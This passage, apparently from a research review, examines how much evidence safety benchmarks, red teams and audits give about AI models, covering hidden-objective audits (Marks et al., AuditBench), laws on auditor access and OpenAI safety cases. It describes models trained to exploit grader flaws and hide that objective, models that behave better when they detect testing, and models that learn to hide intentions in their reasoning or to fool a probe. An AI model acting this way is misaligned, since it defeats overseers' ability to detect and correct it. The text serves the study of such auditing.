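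AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 100 such requests or 1 in 200, a run with no harmful answers is good evidence for the lower rate. The chance of such a run is about 0.5% at the higher rate and 7.4% at the lower, so it is almost 14 times as likely from the safer model. If the two possible rates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000, the chances are 94.9% and 97.4%, and a run with no harmful answers is almost no help in deciding between them.

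Kaur works out how many independent requests a tester would need at different harm rates:

| Harm rate to rule out | To make half that rate ten times more likely, relative to the full rate | To keep the chance of a misleading clean result below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 458 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,602 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,049 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 460,514 | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined had 2,100 requests. Sets of this size can therefore provide good evidence about common harms, but not about rare and catastrophic ones. Kaur objects to calling the sets worthless, and shows that for a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean run on AdvBench is stronger evidence of safety than a single harmful answer is of danger.

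These figures are optimistic for real test sets, in which many requests are variations on a few templates. If 520 requests come in groups of 25 and the answers within each group have a correlation of only 0.1, they provide about as much information as 153 independent requests. Test requests also differ from ordinary use. When Kaur compared two popular test sets with about 9,000 real questions to chatbots, the test requests resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. They may still resemble real attackers' requests, but there is no large public collection of those to compare them with.

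Companies often leave out what readers need for such calculations. In a document about Claude 2, Anthropic reported harmful answers to four of 328 requests, according to Kaur. The testers collected five answers to each request, but the document doesn't give the total number of harmful answers, so readers can't work out how often a user would get one.

A skilled red team can provide far more evidence than a fixed list of requests. Suppose a team breaks 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, a tester would need about 4,400 fixed requests to get equally strong evidence. But if the team also breaks 85% of acceptable models, its failure to break a model lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5. A high success rate therefore doesn't show that a red team can reliably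 tell dangerous models from acceptable ones.

To measure these rates, the team has to practise on models with known faults. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeeded. The measured rate will still be too high if the model under test detects that it is being tested and behaves better than the practice models did.

### What the rules require auditors to verify

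Some dangers don't show up in the rate of harmful answers. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws increasingly call for evidence that AI models have no hidden objectives and won't escape human control. Outside evaluators can usually question a model and read documents about it, but they can seldom examine its internal numbers. Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access the rules assume and the access evaluators have.

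In a comparison of 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks, Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary set of tests, came closest to closing the gap, because many of its claims are about things that tests can measure. California's SB 53, a law on leading AI models, had one of the widest gaps.

Their main argument is that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability or that a bias stays within limits, but can't show that a hidden objective is absent. Dalrymple and colleagues made a similar point about systems that behave well only in tests. The argument holds if the model conceals its objective perfectly, but tests can still detect an objective that the model sometimes reveals.

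The legal side of the argument is more debatable, because a company can comply with SB 53 without proving that its model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu accept this and say they are assessing whether anyone could verify the claims, not whether companies obey the law. They also checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts.

Current law mostly requires developers to assess their own systems and keep records:

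- **General-purpose models in the European Union.** Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them, which includes trying to make them misbehave, and must report serious incidents.
- **High-risk systems in the European Union.** Once the delayed rules apply, providers must keep automatic logs for at least six months and technical documents for ten years. The people who oversee a system must also be able to interpret its output correctly, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that the law doesn't specify how faithful an explanation has to be.
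- **Leading models in California.** Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. Seth and Sankarapu note that an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would also have required outside safety checks and a way to shut models down.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with the European and Californian rules on leading models. It covers models the company has released and, for some risks, models it uses only internally.

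Requiring an outside audit isn't enough if the audit standard is poor. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines five published audits of software that courts use to interpret mixed DNA samples. The standard for these audits is vague, leaves key terms undefined and lets auditors assess each component separately, so an audit can comply with it without achieving its purpose. Auditors who each check only one part of a dosing record could likewise miss the "per dose" mistake.

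Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial with more access. Suppose a developer claims that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. It would provide evidence of three kinds:

1. A probe detects from the model's internal numbers whether a request is for such help.
2. When the developer disables the parts of the network that seem responsible for refusing, the refusals become less common.
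3. The relevant internal pattern appears during safety training and wasn't there before.

An independent verifier would repeat the tests on secure computers, compare the results with thresholds fixed beforehand, and publish the outcome even if the tests failed. Seth and Sankarapu admit that a developer might train a model to satisfy the probe without making it any safer, and that secure computers can't yet handle the largest models at reasonable cost. They would revise their view if ordinary behavioural tests began to catch hidden objectives routinely.

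### Audits of models with hidden objectives

Researchers can test how good auditors are by giving them models with planted objectives. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on documents about supposed flaws in the programs that score language models' answers, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to exploit the flaws, even ones its training had never rewarded it for exploiting, and to hide this objective.

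Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what its objective was. Three teams could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only ask the model questions, and it failed. Seth and Sankarapu cite the experiment as evidence for giving auditors deeper access. But the fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered, and four teams are too few to estimate a success rate.

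In a follow-up that year, Trenton Bricken and colleagues gave the same task to an AI agent. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and the success rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings from many attempts.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger test. They trained 56 versions of a language model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secret loyalty to a country. They used two methods to plant the behaviours and two to teach the models not to confess. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The agent made 16 attempts per model with each set of tools:

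| Tools in addition to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues many varied texts, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model continues answers that the agent's helper has begun for it | 51.6% |
| The agent shifts the model's internal numbers towards honesty | 22.3% |

The most successful tools didn't require access to the model's internal numbers, which counts somewhat against Seth and Sankarapu's proposal. Tools that read or changed those numbers helped with some models, but for other models they were worse than ordinary conversation. One reason is that the agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, often failed to use a tool well or to recognise what mattered in its output, so the result may reflect the agent's limits as much as the tools'. The experiment also didn't include the probes that Seth and Sankarapu recommend.

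The agent's success depended heavily on how researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing the behaviour. It did much worse on models trained on example conversations, and the best tools helped it little when those models had also received the stronger training against confessing. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour a naturally occurring hidden objective would resemble.

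At these rates, an unsuccessful search may prove little. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If an agent that finds 58% of such behaviours and never raises a false alarm searches the model and finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 4.5%. Even this figure is optimistic, because it assumes no false alarms. Sheshadri and colleagues' agent was told that every model had a hidden behaviour, so they couldn't measure how often it would report one in a model that had none.

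### OpenAI's safety cases and outside assessors

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before they train a leading model by reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review it, and each could veto the training. If nobody responded to an urgent safety alert in time, the training would pause automatically. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers would store agents' transcripts in a form nobody could alter. Automated graders wouldn't see a model's chain of thought, since a model that earns rewards for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions.

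The proposal covers only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model. OpenAI also concedes that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the proposal but doubts that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count an agent's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Attempts are also easier to measure statistically than successes because they are more common.

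By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or use. It also invited four organisations to examine its work from the inside. One of them, Apollo Research, has a team of six for four months. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo will assess four claims:

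- Training did not encourage models to work against their developers.
- Strong tests don't provoke them into doing so.
- They haven't tried it during internal use.
- If they did, monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Evidence for the last claim would be directly relevant to the premise about the record. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may remove confidential details from them, but it can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

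The assessors have less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that some can talk freely only with employees OpenAI approved. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The limit on talking to employees matters for a safety case because they may know of doubts that nobody wrote down.

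### Studies that would test the premises

Apollo's reports will concern one company's models. To find out whether auditable reasoning makes systems more trustworthy in general, researchers need comparisons in which the reasoning record is the main difference. These results would count for or against each premise:

| Premise | Test | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Experts earn rewards for getting false steps past the checkers. | At least one checker rejects every false step. | All the checkers accept a false step. |
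| Record | Researchers plant influences on decisions, such as the doctor's rank. | Traces disclose kinds of influence that training never covered. | Traces give other reasons for the decisions. |
| Audit | Auditors look for planted faults with and without traces. | Traces help them find more faults without more false alarms. | Traces don't help, or only make auditors more confident. |
| Values | Pharmacists and parents judge decisions that obey the specification. | They rarely object. | They often object, or disagree with one another. |
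| World | Outsiders choose unfamiliar conditions in advance. | The system stays safe or asks for help. | It approves unsafe orders without warning. |
| Scale | Researchers compare auditable and opaque systems of equal ability. | The auditable system fails less often at an acceptable cost. | It fails as often, or nobody can build one of equal ability. |

To test the audit premise, researchers could build many versions of the dosing assistant, half of them with planted faults. They would randomly assign auditors to see either the assistant's decisions alone or the decisions with their traces. A third group could see explanations written by another model without access to the original reasoning, since even an uninformative explanation can make people more confident. If auditors find 40% of the faults without traces and 60% with them, about 97 independent audits of faulty versions in each group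 would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The versions without faults would show how often auditors raise false alarms, which AuditBench couldn't measure.

The planted faults should include both visible ones, such as a wrong multiplication, and ones that a trace may conceal, such as deference to a doctor's rank. If auditors with traces find more wrong multiplications but fewer cases of deference than auditors without them, traces help with one kind of fault and mislead people about the other, which an average over all the faults would hide.

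To test the scale premise, researchers must compare an auditable system with an opaque one of equal ability, because a weaker system may fail less often simply by attempting less. They should give both systems the same tasks, count refusals as well as harmful errors, and put equal effort into testing each. If building the auditable system takes ten times as much computation, they should also compare it with an opaque system whose developers used the extra computation to improve safety. Otherwise they could credit the reasoning record with an improvement that any use of the extra computation would have produced.

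To test the world premise, an independent group could write down a set of changes before the developers finish the system and keep them secret until the test. These might include a scale that reads in pounds, a newborn unit and a change in how doctors write their orders. The developers would state in advance which conditions their guarantee covers. An unsafe approval under one of those conditions would refute the guarantee. Under any other condition, it would show that the system can't recognise the limits of its guarantee, which may be just as dangerous on a ward. Once the developers have seen the changes, they can prepare their next system for them, so the group needs a new set.

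Measuring failure rates in use mainly takes time. Suppose harmful errors occur in 1 of 1,000 orders with an opaque assistant and 1 of 2,000 with an auditable one. Researchers would need about 47,000 orders for each assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, which would take a ward with 100 orders a day well over a year. They would need more if errors came in clusters, for instance because one faulty scale affected many children. Several hospitals could share the work if they counted orders and errors in the same way and published both numbers. They should also count near misses, such as an overdose that the assistant approved but a nurse stopped, because these are more common than injuries and would reveal a difference sooner.
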